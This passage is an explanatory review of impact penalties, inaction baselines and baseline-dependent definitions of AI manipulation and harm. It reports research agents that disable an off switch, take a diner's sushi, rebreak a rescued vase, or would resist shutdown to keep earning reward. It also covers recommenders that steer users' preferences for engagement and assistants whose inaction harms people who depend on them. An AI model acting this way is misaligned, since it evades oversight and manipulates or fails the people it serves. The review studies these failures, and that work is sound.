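*d* = average over all *q* of |*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)|

The tasks do not have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in their tests. They think this works because very different goals often depend on the same things. Broken equipment, for example, hinders many kinds of factory work.

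Attainable utility counts gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability, as defined above, counts only losses. The difference matters when an agent that does nothing would be switched off. Disabling the off switch lets the agent do more than it could in the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the inaction baseline, those with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, and those with penalties for any change left it alone. But a penalty for any change also discourages improvements. Either formula can be set to count only losses or all changes, so the designer has to decide whether making something better counts as impact.

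### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every state-action pair and updates it after each move. The researchers ran every combination with 20 random seeds, for 10,000 episodes each. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They scaled performance so that 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the behavior they wanted to avoid. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights solved the problem.

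One board is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With no penalty, agents scored 0.8, so they mostly left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, they scored 0. They took the dish away because the diner would otherwise eat the sushi, which would move the world irreversibly away from its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this failure interference. Neither inaction baseline caused it, because the diner also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

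On another board, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability scored 0, because they took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. This failure is called offsetting. All the agents whose penalties used the stepwise baseline or the starting state, in which the vase is whole, avoided it.

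On the third board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, so the unreachability penalty is the same for both, and agents with that penalty scored 0 with every baseline.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, with starting-state baseline | Vase, with inaction baseline | Box, with any baseline |
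|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No interference | Offsetting if discounted, none if undiscounted | Pushes the box into the corner |
| Relative reachability | Interference | Offsetting, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Keeps the box movable |
| Attainable utility | Interference | Offsetting if it counts any change; mixed results if it counts only losses | Keeps the box movable |

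Some of the successes in the table are weak evidence for the measures. Unreachability avoids interference only because the sushi board can never return to its starting state, whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and has no influence on the agent. The undiscounted, loss-only measures avoid offsetting because the agent can put the vase back on the belt, so they never penalize taking it off. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the mixed results for attainable utility come from agents that had not finished learning.

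The boards are tiny, and the researchers built them to provoke these failures, so the scores don't indicate how often a real system would fail. They do show that a baseline can cause harm by itself. Agents without a penalty almost never destroyed the rescued vase, while agents penalized for departing from inaction did so reliably.

### Why the agent puts the vase back

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the agent has just earned 50 points for rescuing the vase, 15 steps remain, and it loses 1 point for each step in which the world differs from the baseline. In the baseline, the agent never acts and the vase breaks. If the agent does nothing more after the rescue, the vase stays whole and the agent loses 15 points, ending with 35. If it undoes the rescue and the difference is gone after 2 steps, it loses 2 points and ends with 48.

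Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help. With a penalty of *p* per step, the agent earns 50 − 15*p* by staying put and 50 − 2*p* by undoing the rescue, so undoing it earns more for any positive *p*. Undoing the rescue stops being worthwhile only when *p* reaches 25, and by then the agent has no reason to rescue the vase.

The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. The agent loses 1 point for the rescue because it differs from doing nothing at that moment. On the next step, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent loses nothing by standing still and finishes with 49 points. Putting the vase back would count as a new change and lose the agent another point, for a total of 48.

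Penalizing each effect only once can miss delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent avoids the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, which they call rollouts. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. If the vase breaks only in the first, the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give less weight to more distant steps.

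### Four objections to the inaction baselines

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, collected the main objections to these methods. The first is that inaction is often dangerous. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but a program that stops steering on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially awkward here, because at every moment it compares the program's action with what would happen if the program stopped steering. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their own method. On a winding road, the no-op always leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the program gets no penalty for spilling it. Measuring from the start of the drive may not help either, because the car was already moving if the program took over from a human driver.

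Offsetting is also sometimes the right thing to do. Lindner and colleagues use an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the vase breaks and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses the 10 points when it opens the door, because a rollout in which it then does nothing ends with a broken vase. Closing the door would not restore those points and would lose it another, so it leaves the door open. With the inaction baseline, in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, the agent loses 1 point by closing the door but avoids losing 10, so it closes the door.

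The inaction baseline therefore gives the right result for the door but the wrong one for the conveyor belt, while the stepwise baseline does the opposite. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the role each change plays in the task. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the rescued vase alone because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. They suggest that a causal diagram of the task could distinguish these two kinds of change, at least for tasks with a clear goal state. But using such a diagram requires knowing what the task is for, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

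Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change soon afterwards is usually harmless, but reversing one from years ago could badly hurt people whose plans depend on it. In the door example, a short memory would be enough.

The third objection comes from chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny disturbances can grow into large effects. An agent that crosses a room may alter next month's storms, so every action appears to have an enormous impact compared with a no-op. If the impact penalty has a high weight, the agent does nothing, and if the weight is low enough to let the agent move, it may also allow serious damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent can trace more of the consequences of its actions.

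Armstrong and Levinstein described an early version of this problem, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and tips a very close election. They think this should count as low impact, since many small things could have decided the vote. They therefore compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. If the AI could not have predicted the effect of the apricots, serving them barely changes either candidate's chances.

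Finally, the deviation measure has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with a plant that is shut down. Suppose one reaction produces 10 tonnes of toxic waste and another produces 40 tonnes of oxygen for the same output. The penalty favors the toxic reaction. If the penalty is weighted very heavily, the system closes the plant, and at any lower weight it still prefers the toxic reaction. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is also a change.

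Naiff and Goel discuss a more extreme version, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass that moves, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a useful measure has to specify what humans care about. Relative reachability and attainable utility don't name these things directly, but both give weights to states or tasks. Equal weights are also a choice, and a strange one, because they treat changes to people and changes to gravel as equally important.

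The weight *β* or *μ* is hard to set even with a good measure. A cautious designer might start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower the weight a million times with no visible effect, and then skip the useful range and enter the dangerous one on the next step.

### A trapped person and an unbroken vat

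*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld to show what the stepwise baseline does when someone already needs help. The gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal quickly. It can smash vats, and in some versions a person is trapped in one.

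In one version, smashing the occupied vat gives the agent a shortcut to the goal. Agents with no penalty freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes because the vat was in the way. When the researchers added a loss-only penalty measured from the stepwise no-op, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so leaving them there incurs no penalty, while breaking the vat is penalized because it reduces what the agent can do later.

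Adding a reward for improving the other person's position, also measured from the no-op, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. The agent then broke almost every vat in that version but still avoided breaking vats when nobody was trapped. Tong and colleagues designed the boards to create this conflict, and the trapped person never moves, so the study is more of a demonstration than a test. The no-op worked as a reference point once the agent was rewarded for helping the person, but that reward had to be added separately.

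### Attempts to repair the baseline

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adapts the do-nothing baseline to chaotic environments. Its test boards are built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns and should leave the others intact. Some boards contain "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, so no single board can represent what would have happened without the agent.

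They use a distribution of inaction outcomes instead. They run the board without the agent for as long as the episode lasted, continue for 1,000 more steps, and record how often each type of cell appears in each place. They do the same for the board as the agent left it. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which reflects how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Random changes mostly average out, although even two runs without an agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells.

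Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only to test agents, because it requires simulating the whole board and because an agent trained on it would learn to pass that particular test. During training they tried a simple starting-state penalty. In open areas with spawners, it encouraged agents to destroy the spawners so that no new patterns could appear. This is the sushi problem in a much less predictable world. With heavier penalties, agents never finished their tasks. "Every baseline has its disadvantage", they write, and they leave the best choice for training as an open problem.

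Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want to avoid side effects because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a possible future task, which is to reach a state chosen at random. Breaking a vase would reduce that reward, because the agent could no longer do any task that needs the vase. On its own, this reward again makes the agent take food away from a diner, since eaten food is useless for future tasks.

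To prevent that, the researchers imagine a second agent that did nothing during the first task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the imagined one needs *n*′, the credit in a predictable world is the smaller of *γ*^*n* and *γ*^*n*′. With *γ* = 0.9, an agent that needs 3 steps when the imagined one needs 5 gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, as if it had also needed 5. If the diner eats the sushi in the imagined agent's world, tasks that need the sushi earn no credit, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the sushi.

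With exact calculations, this version avoided both interference and side effects on every board where the researchers could run them. The hardest board needed too much memory for exact calculations, so they approximated them with a neural network. On the sushi board, the approximate version interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the imagined agent. On the board with three boxes and three coins, it still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. Their proof that the method removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without randomness.

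The imagined agent does nothing from the start of the episode, so the method makes the shopping agent close the door but can also bring back unwanted offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent that by continuing to reward the agent while the task stays complete, for example while the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. The reward might be so large that the agent ignores the side effects of staying in such a state. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

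### Reversible actions as a default

A more practical rule lets an agent do anything that someone can undo, and makes it stop or ask before doing anything else. This appears to favor no outcome, because it keeps every option open. The 2020 experiments included a simple form of it, a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The reward worked when the agent could finish its task without any irreversible action. On the boards with coins, collecting the first coin was irreversible. After that, the agent could no longer earn the reward, so it pushed boxes against walls to save time and caused as many side effects as an agent with no such reward.

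Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply the idea to language-model agents that edit files, query databases and send messages through software tools. They sort tool calls into five classes. R0 calls have no outside effect. The agent can undo R1 calls exactly and can make up for R2 calls at a known, limited cost. Recovery from an R3 call needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort, and R4 calls are irreversible. By default, their software asks for approval for R2 to R4 calls, and it treats any tool it does not recognize as R4. They have drafted labels for 536 tools.

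The labels are not well tested. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. In a replay of recorded agent runs, the software would have asked for approval before all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to an attack. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have caught 18. The software would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web pages as a possible channel for leaking data. Nobody has shown that the system reduces harm in actual use.

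The experiments on undoing actions are more convincing, because anyone can check whether a file has the right contents. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four variants of the test, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the colleague's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work, but when both had edited the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created in a database returned the database to its earlier state, but lost a row that someone else had since added.

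This is the starting-state baseline's problem occurring in real software. Restoring everything to its earlier state also undoes the work other people have done since. An agent that offers to undo its actions therefore has to track later changes too, and whether an action is reversible depends on when it is undone, which backups exist, and who is affected.

The classes also apply only to actions. Suppose an assistant can book the nonrefundable €35 train ticket to Paris or wait for the traveler to approve. Booking is hard to undo, so the assistant waits. If the train sells out in the meantime, she can't undo that either, but the software has nothing to classify because the assistant made no tool call. A rule that favors reversible actions treats waiting as harmless, even when the chance to act is about to disappear.

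### What a no-op assumes

Somebody has to define a no-op, even though it looks like the absence of a choice. Armstrong and Levinstein define it as the AI never having been turned on. In the 2018 gridworlds, it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better no-op for a car would be to keep following the road, but they admit that this is hard to define without referring to the task. A program that keeps a car on the road is also doing something, so making the no-op safe for driving requires building in a judgment about how to drive.

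The no-op is procedurally neutral in a narrow sense, since the rule is defined without reference to which outcome it produces or who benefits. It also appears neutral in its effects because of how the penalty is calculated. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Krakovna and colleagues defend this in the 2020 paper by arguing that the bad outcomes of a default course of action are not the agent's side effects, because the agent does not cause them. This is a reasonable way to stop an agent from taking a diner's lunch. It works less well as a general account of responsibility, because the case of the boat owner and the drowning swimmer depends on the owner's duty to help. It fits even less well once people depend on a system. If a driving program does nothing, a driver who has handed over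 the wheel is in danger because the program was supposed to be steering.

Dependence can also make two inaction baselines give different results. Suppose the traveler asks her assistant on Monday to get her to Paris on Friday, and then stops looking for trains herself. The assistant does nothing all week. Its impact is zero at every step compared with a no-op, but it made her miss the trip compared with a week in which she never had the assistant and bought the €58 evening seat herself.

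## Definitions of manipulation and what they compare a person against

An AI system can change its users as well as its surroundings. To say that a system changed someone, we need to know what that person would have been like without it, so many definitions of manipulation depend on a baseline. The baseline is harder to choose for a person than for physical objects in a room, because people change on their own and nobody can rerun part of someone's life to see how it would have gone without the system.

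Suppose a woman starts using a news recommender when politics makes up 20% of her preferred reading. After three months it makes up 35%. With no recommender it would have been 30%, perhaps because of an election. With a chronological feed it would have been 40%, because the political accounts she follows post constantly. When she thinks it over, she says she would like 25%.

| Baseline | Politics in the baseline | Measured influence of the recommender |
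|---|---|---|
| The reader at the start | 20% | +15 points |
| The reader with no recommender | 30% | +5 points |
| The reader with a chronological feed | 40% | −5 points |
| The reader's own considered wish | 25% | +10 points |

All four figures are correct, but they support different conclusions. The recommender made her more political than she was before, but less political than a chronological feed would have made her. The natural shift accounts for 10 of the 15 points, and the recommender for the other 5.

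The baseline can also change which of two products looks worse. Suppose a rival recommender would have left her at 27%. That is closer than the original product's result to her starting point (7 points away instead of 15), to life without a recommender (3 instead of 5) and to her own wish (2 instead of 10). But it is further from the chronological feed's result (13 points instead of 5).

### Four elements of manipulation

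Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it reliably acts on that incentive through something like planning. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means the influence leaves them worse off.

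Harm is the element that most clearly needs a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the person's initial state. Carroll and colleagues reject it because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them. A news recommender that keeps a reader informed changes her beliefs every day. In the example, using this baseline would also attribute the 10 points that came from the election to the recommender.

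Some researchers class all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to judge whether it is harmful. This definition would include a program that chooses math exercises to change what students know, even though that change is the reason for using the program.

Measuring from the natural shift solves part of the problem, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it rests on an unstated value judgment. People left alone might become more polarized, and a system that reproduced this change would count as having no influence. They also ask what the absence of a recommender means. It could mean random recommendations, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. For the woman in the example, the measured influence has opposite signs under two of these baselines.

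### Estimating a natural shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a platform to estimate natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and process all the available content and fully control how her preferences changed. Nobody has data on such a person, so they use a recommender that shows items at random as an approximation.

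They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and an item as another list, *x*. The item's value to her is the product *u·x*, which is high when the two lists match. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. The platform collects records of what its past recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
2. A neural network learns to predict her next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training rewards predictions that would explain her actual next choice.
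3. The platform simulates a random recommender. It draws a random selection of items, draws a choice that fits the predicted preferences, adds both to the history and repeats.
4. It averages many simulated histories to get the natural shift.

To connect preferences to choices, the second step assumes that the chance of picking an item is proportional to its frequency in the selection multiplied by *e*^(*β* *u·x*). The higher *β* is, the more predictably the user picks what she values most.

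Past recommenders have already influenced existing users, so another network estimates these users' initial preferences from their later choices. The simulation then starts from those estimates.

### Penalizing departures from it

The penalty measures how much less the chosen items would have appealed to the person in the baseline:

*D* = sum over time of the expected value of (*x·u* − *x·u*′)

Here *u* stands for the user's preferences under the recommender and *u*′ for her preferences in the baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the initial preferences and the natural shift, because they don't fully trust either. In their experiments, the recommender's reward for an item is the equally weighted sum of the item's value to the user as she is, as she was at the start, and as she would have been with random recommendations.

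Suppose an angry political article is worth 9 to the reader as the system has changed them, 1 to the reader at the start and 2 to the reader in the random baseline. A local news article is worth 6, 5 and 5 to the same three versions of the reader. A system that maximizes current engagement shows the angry article. The penalized system shows the local one because its three values add up to 16, compared with 12 for the angry article.

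Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130° and behaved more predictably near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering them toward one of those points. Some recommenders maximized only immediate value, while others used reinforcement learning to maximize value over time.

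| Recommender | Value to current user | Value to initial user | Value to user in random baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate value | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term value | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate value, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term value, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender drove users to one region of the circle. They liked what they chose there, but with preferences shaped by random recommendations, they would have disliked the same choices. The penalty prevented most of this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The penalized recommender's high total is unsurprising because it was trained to maximize that total.

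These results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained them on the neural network's imitation of those users, the penalized long-term recommender still scored 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. But for the unpenalized recommender in the table, the network overestimated the value to the user in the random baseline, at 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a platform that looked only at the estimate could have missed that the true value was negative.

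The researchers designed the simulation so that there was something to gain by steering users, and it represents preferences as directions on a circle, which is simpler than real preferences are. The experiments show the method can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but they don't show that any platform's users have shifted this way.

Simulated users in the baseline, who saw random items, also drifted, but in the opposite direction from those with engagement-maximizing recommenders. On a real platform, a random recommender would show whatever people uploaded. If half of the articles were about politics, half of the recommendations would be too, and the reader's "natural" interest in politics would partly reflect what publishers produce.

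### Removing the reward for changing someone

A designer can also make sure that the system gains nothing from the change, without penalizing the change itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for what they call a delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be one, since few people would trust an engineer to write down which beliefs the system should promote.

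A recommendation can lead to clicks by two causal paths. The article may suit the reader's tastes, or it may change her tastes so that she clicks more later. The path-specific objective counts only the first:

1. The designer chooses a default action or policy, such as random recommendations.
2. The designer estimates how the delicate state would develop under that default. This estimate is the "natural distribution".
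3. The system scores each possible action as if the delicate state had developed in that way.
4. It takes the action with the highest score.

The score for an action *a* is the reward it would earn if the delicate state *Z* were fixed at the value that the default action *ā* would have produced. In the reading example, the system would score a political article by how likely a reader with a 30% taste for politics is to click on it, so raising that taste to 35% wouldn't improve the score.

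Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the natural distribution. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how the state usually develops, or fix the state at its initial value. The last is easiest and works best when the state would have changed little anyway.

In their first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. It ignores the benefits of changing the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but still responds when that state changes.

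The second experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the version that simulated a random policy did slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, because recommending accurately means showing people more of what they already like.

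Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The drift also weakens the case for treating random recommendations as the absence of influence.

The method is also hard to check from outside, because experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people would have developed. Someone has to decide what counts as delicate. In the experiment, the researchers protected users' interests but let the recommender build users' loyalty to the platform.

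### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to both methods because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself.

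People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them by suggesting recipes would be helping him, but a penalty for departing from natural shifts would still apply. People care about how they change, too. A reader may be happy to become more political by reading good journalism, but not by using an app that has learned which headlines make her angry.

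For the woman with the news recommender, this approach would use the 25% baseline. A system that brought her down from 35% to 25% would be doing what she asked. If the baseline were instead the 30% she would be at without a recommender, the system would have moved her from 5 points above it to 5 points below. A penalty based only on distance would be the same for both.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes. They admit that a recommender might respond by changing people's meta-preferences. The woman who wants 25% today might want 35% after another three months with the app, which would change the baseline too. Sunstein raised the same difficulty about judging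 a nudge by people's views before or after it.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) similarly suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and that satisfying certain meta-preferences might be wrong. People's answers are still the most direct evidence of what they want, and recording them before the system has had much influence at least keeps the baseline fixed.

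### Judging the method instead of the outcome

Other definitions depend on how a system influences people and don't require knowing how they would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues quote one by Daniel Susser and co-authors, who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. If the news app falsely tells the reader that three of her friends have just read a political article, the method is deceptive whether politics ends up as 30% or 35% of her reading, and even if she ignores the message.

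Such a definition can apply to a single message and cover failed attempts, which a measure of outcomes would miss. But its terms are hard to define. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while one who knows but does not agree has been coerced. But Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works.

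Covertness is also hard to measure. Users may misunderstand how a recommender works, and asking whether they noticed a particular effect may prompt them to say yes. Hardly anyone understands a recommender in detail, so a standard that required such understanding would class almost all recommendations as covert.

Intent raises a different problem because defining it usually reintroduces a comparison. Under a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. This compares the system's options rather than the ways the reader's life could go. Checking it requires knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which nobody can observe directly in many AI systems.

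A definition based on method can also exclude large effects. If the app openly ranks articles by predicted clicks, uses no tricks and makes the reader miserable, it may not have manipulated her. Someone who wants to prevent that outcome needs to measure it against a baseline.

### When the standard itself changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. They write *θ* for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how she judges outcomes, and *R_θ* for her judgments in that state. They say a system influences someone if it makes any sequence of her mental states more or less likely than it would be if the system always took a no-op (an action that does nothing).

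In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first and rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Bob would never have wanted this under his original preferences, but he would always want it once he has changed.

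The researchers compare eight objectives:

| Which preferences the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she had at the start | She may get stuck with them |
| Those she would have had at each moment without the system | The system may still influence her, and can't help her improve on her natural development |
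| Those she has at each moment, but only if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the sets she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

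The fourth row uses the natural shift as a standard for judging outcomes. This standard does not stop a system from changing people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement from his AI assistant, and he would hate it if he became one. If the assistant judges outcomes by the preferences Derek would have had without it, it encourages him to write, because those preferences favor poetry, and it keeps encouraging him after he has become miserable.

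The final row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence only when every version of the person would accept the result. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any policy if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. This protects Bob, but his two sets of preferences conflict so strongly that the system can do nothing for him. The proposal also privileges inaction, which is the only option that doesn't need unanimous approval.

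Carroll and colleagues also note that people's verdict can change with the story even when the mathematics stays the same. If the system introduced Bob to difficult music that he came to love, many people would approve of the influence, although the numbers could still be −100 and +100. A formula that uses only the numbers would treat the two cases alike. They conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make contestable judgments about which influences are legitimate.

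### Harm compared with a default action

Formal definitions of harm face the same choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

expected harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U* is how good the outcome is for the person. The formula counts only cases where she would have been better off under the default, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

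In one illustration, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive under either treatment. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived, which makes its expected harm 0.1. The expected benefit, meaning the share of patients saved who would otherwise have died, is 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both. A system that compares only survival rates rates the treatments equally, but one that gives extra weight to harm chooses Treatment 1.

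The definition does not supply the default action. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she fails to benefit him but does not harm him, because the default is that he gets none. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues say that no single default suits every case. They see having to choose one as an advantage, because it makes people state a comparison they would otherwise leave implicit.

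### Harm compared with a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead. An action harms someone if her outcome is below that level and taking this action rather than an alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

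Their main example is a self-driving car that comes up behind a stationary car. The self-driving car must give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it would crash in 8. It steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob slightly, whereas the collision would have injured him severely. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him, so the dispute also depends on whether alerting him counts as one of the alternatives.

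Beckers and colleagues criticize the use of a default action with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, there is no harm under the formula, because the doctor did that. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should be giving no treatment when the question is about the drug's effects.

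In their own counterexample, Bob has $1, Alice steals some of it, and Eve takes pity and replaces it. Bob ends up with $1. If that is his default level, the theft did not harm him, however much Alice took.

Both definitions apply to the news reader. Suppose she loses one point of well-being for each percentage point her reading is above or below the 25% she wants. She loses 10 points with the recommender, and would lose 5 without one and 15 with a chronological feed. If the default action is to offer no recommender, the recommender harms her by 5 points. If the default action is to offer a chronological feed, the recommender doesn't harm her and she gains 5 points. With a default utility, the answer depends on what she is entitled to expect. If she is entitled to lose no more than 8 points, the recommender harms her, provided that offering no recommender was a real alternative. If the limit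 is 12, it doesn't harm her.

Neither definition settles what she is owed, just as Nozick's baselines did not settle this for threats and offers. The definitions do help a user and a company in a dispute identify exactly what they disagree about. The risk is that the company will choose the default.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

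The article forbids certain techniques, and the words "objective, or the effect" mean that a company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behavior. The article also requires comparing what people decided with what they would otherwise have decided, but it does not specify what would be different in that alternative case. The most natural reading is that only the forbidden technique is removed and the rest of the system stays the same.

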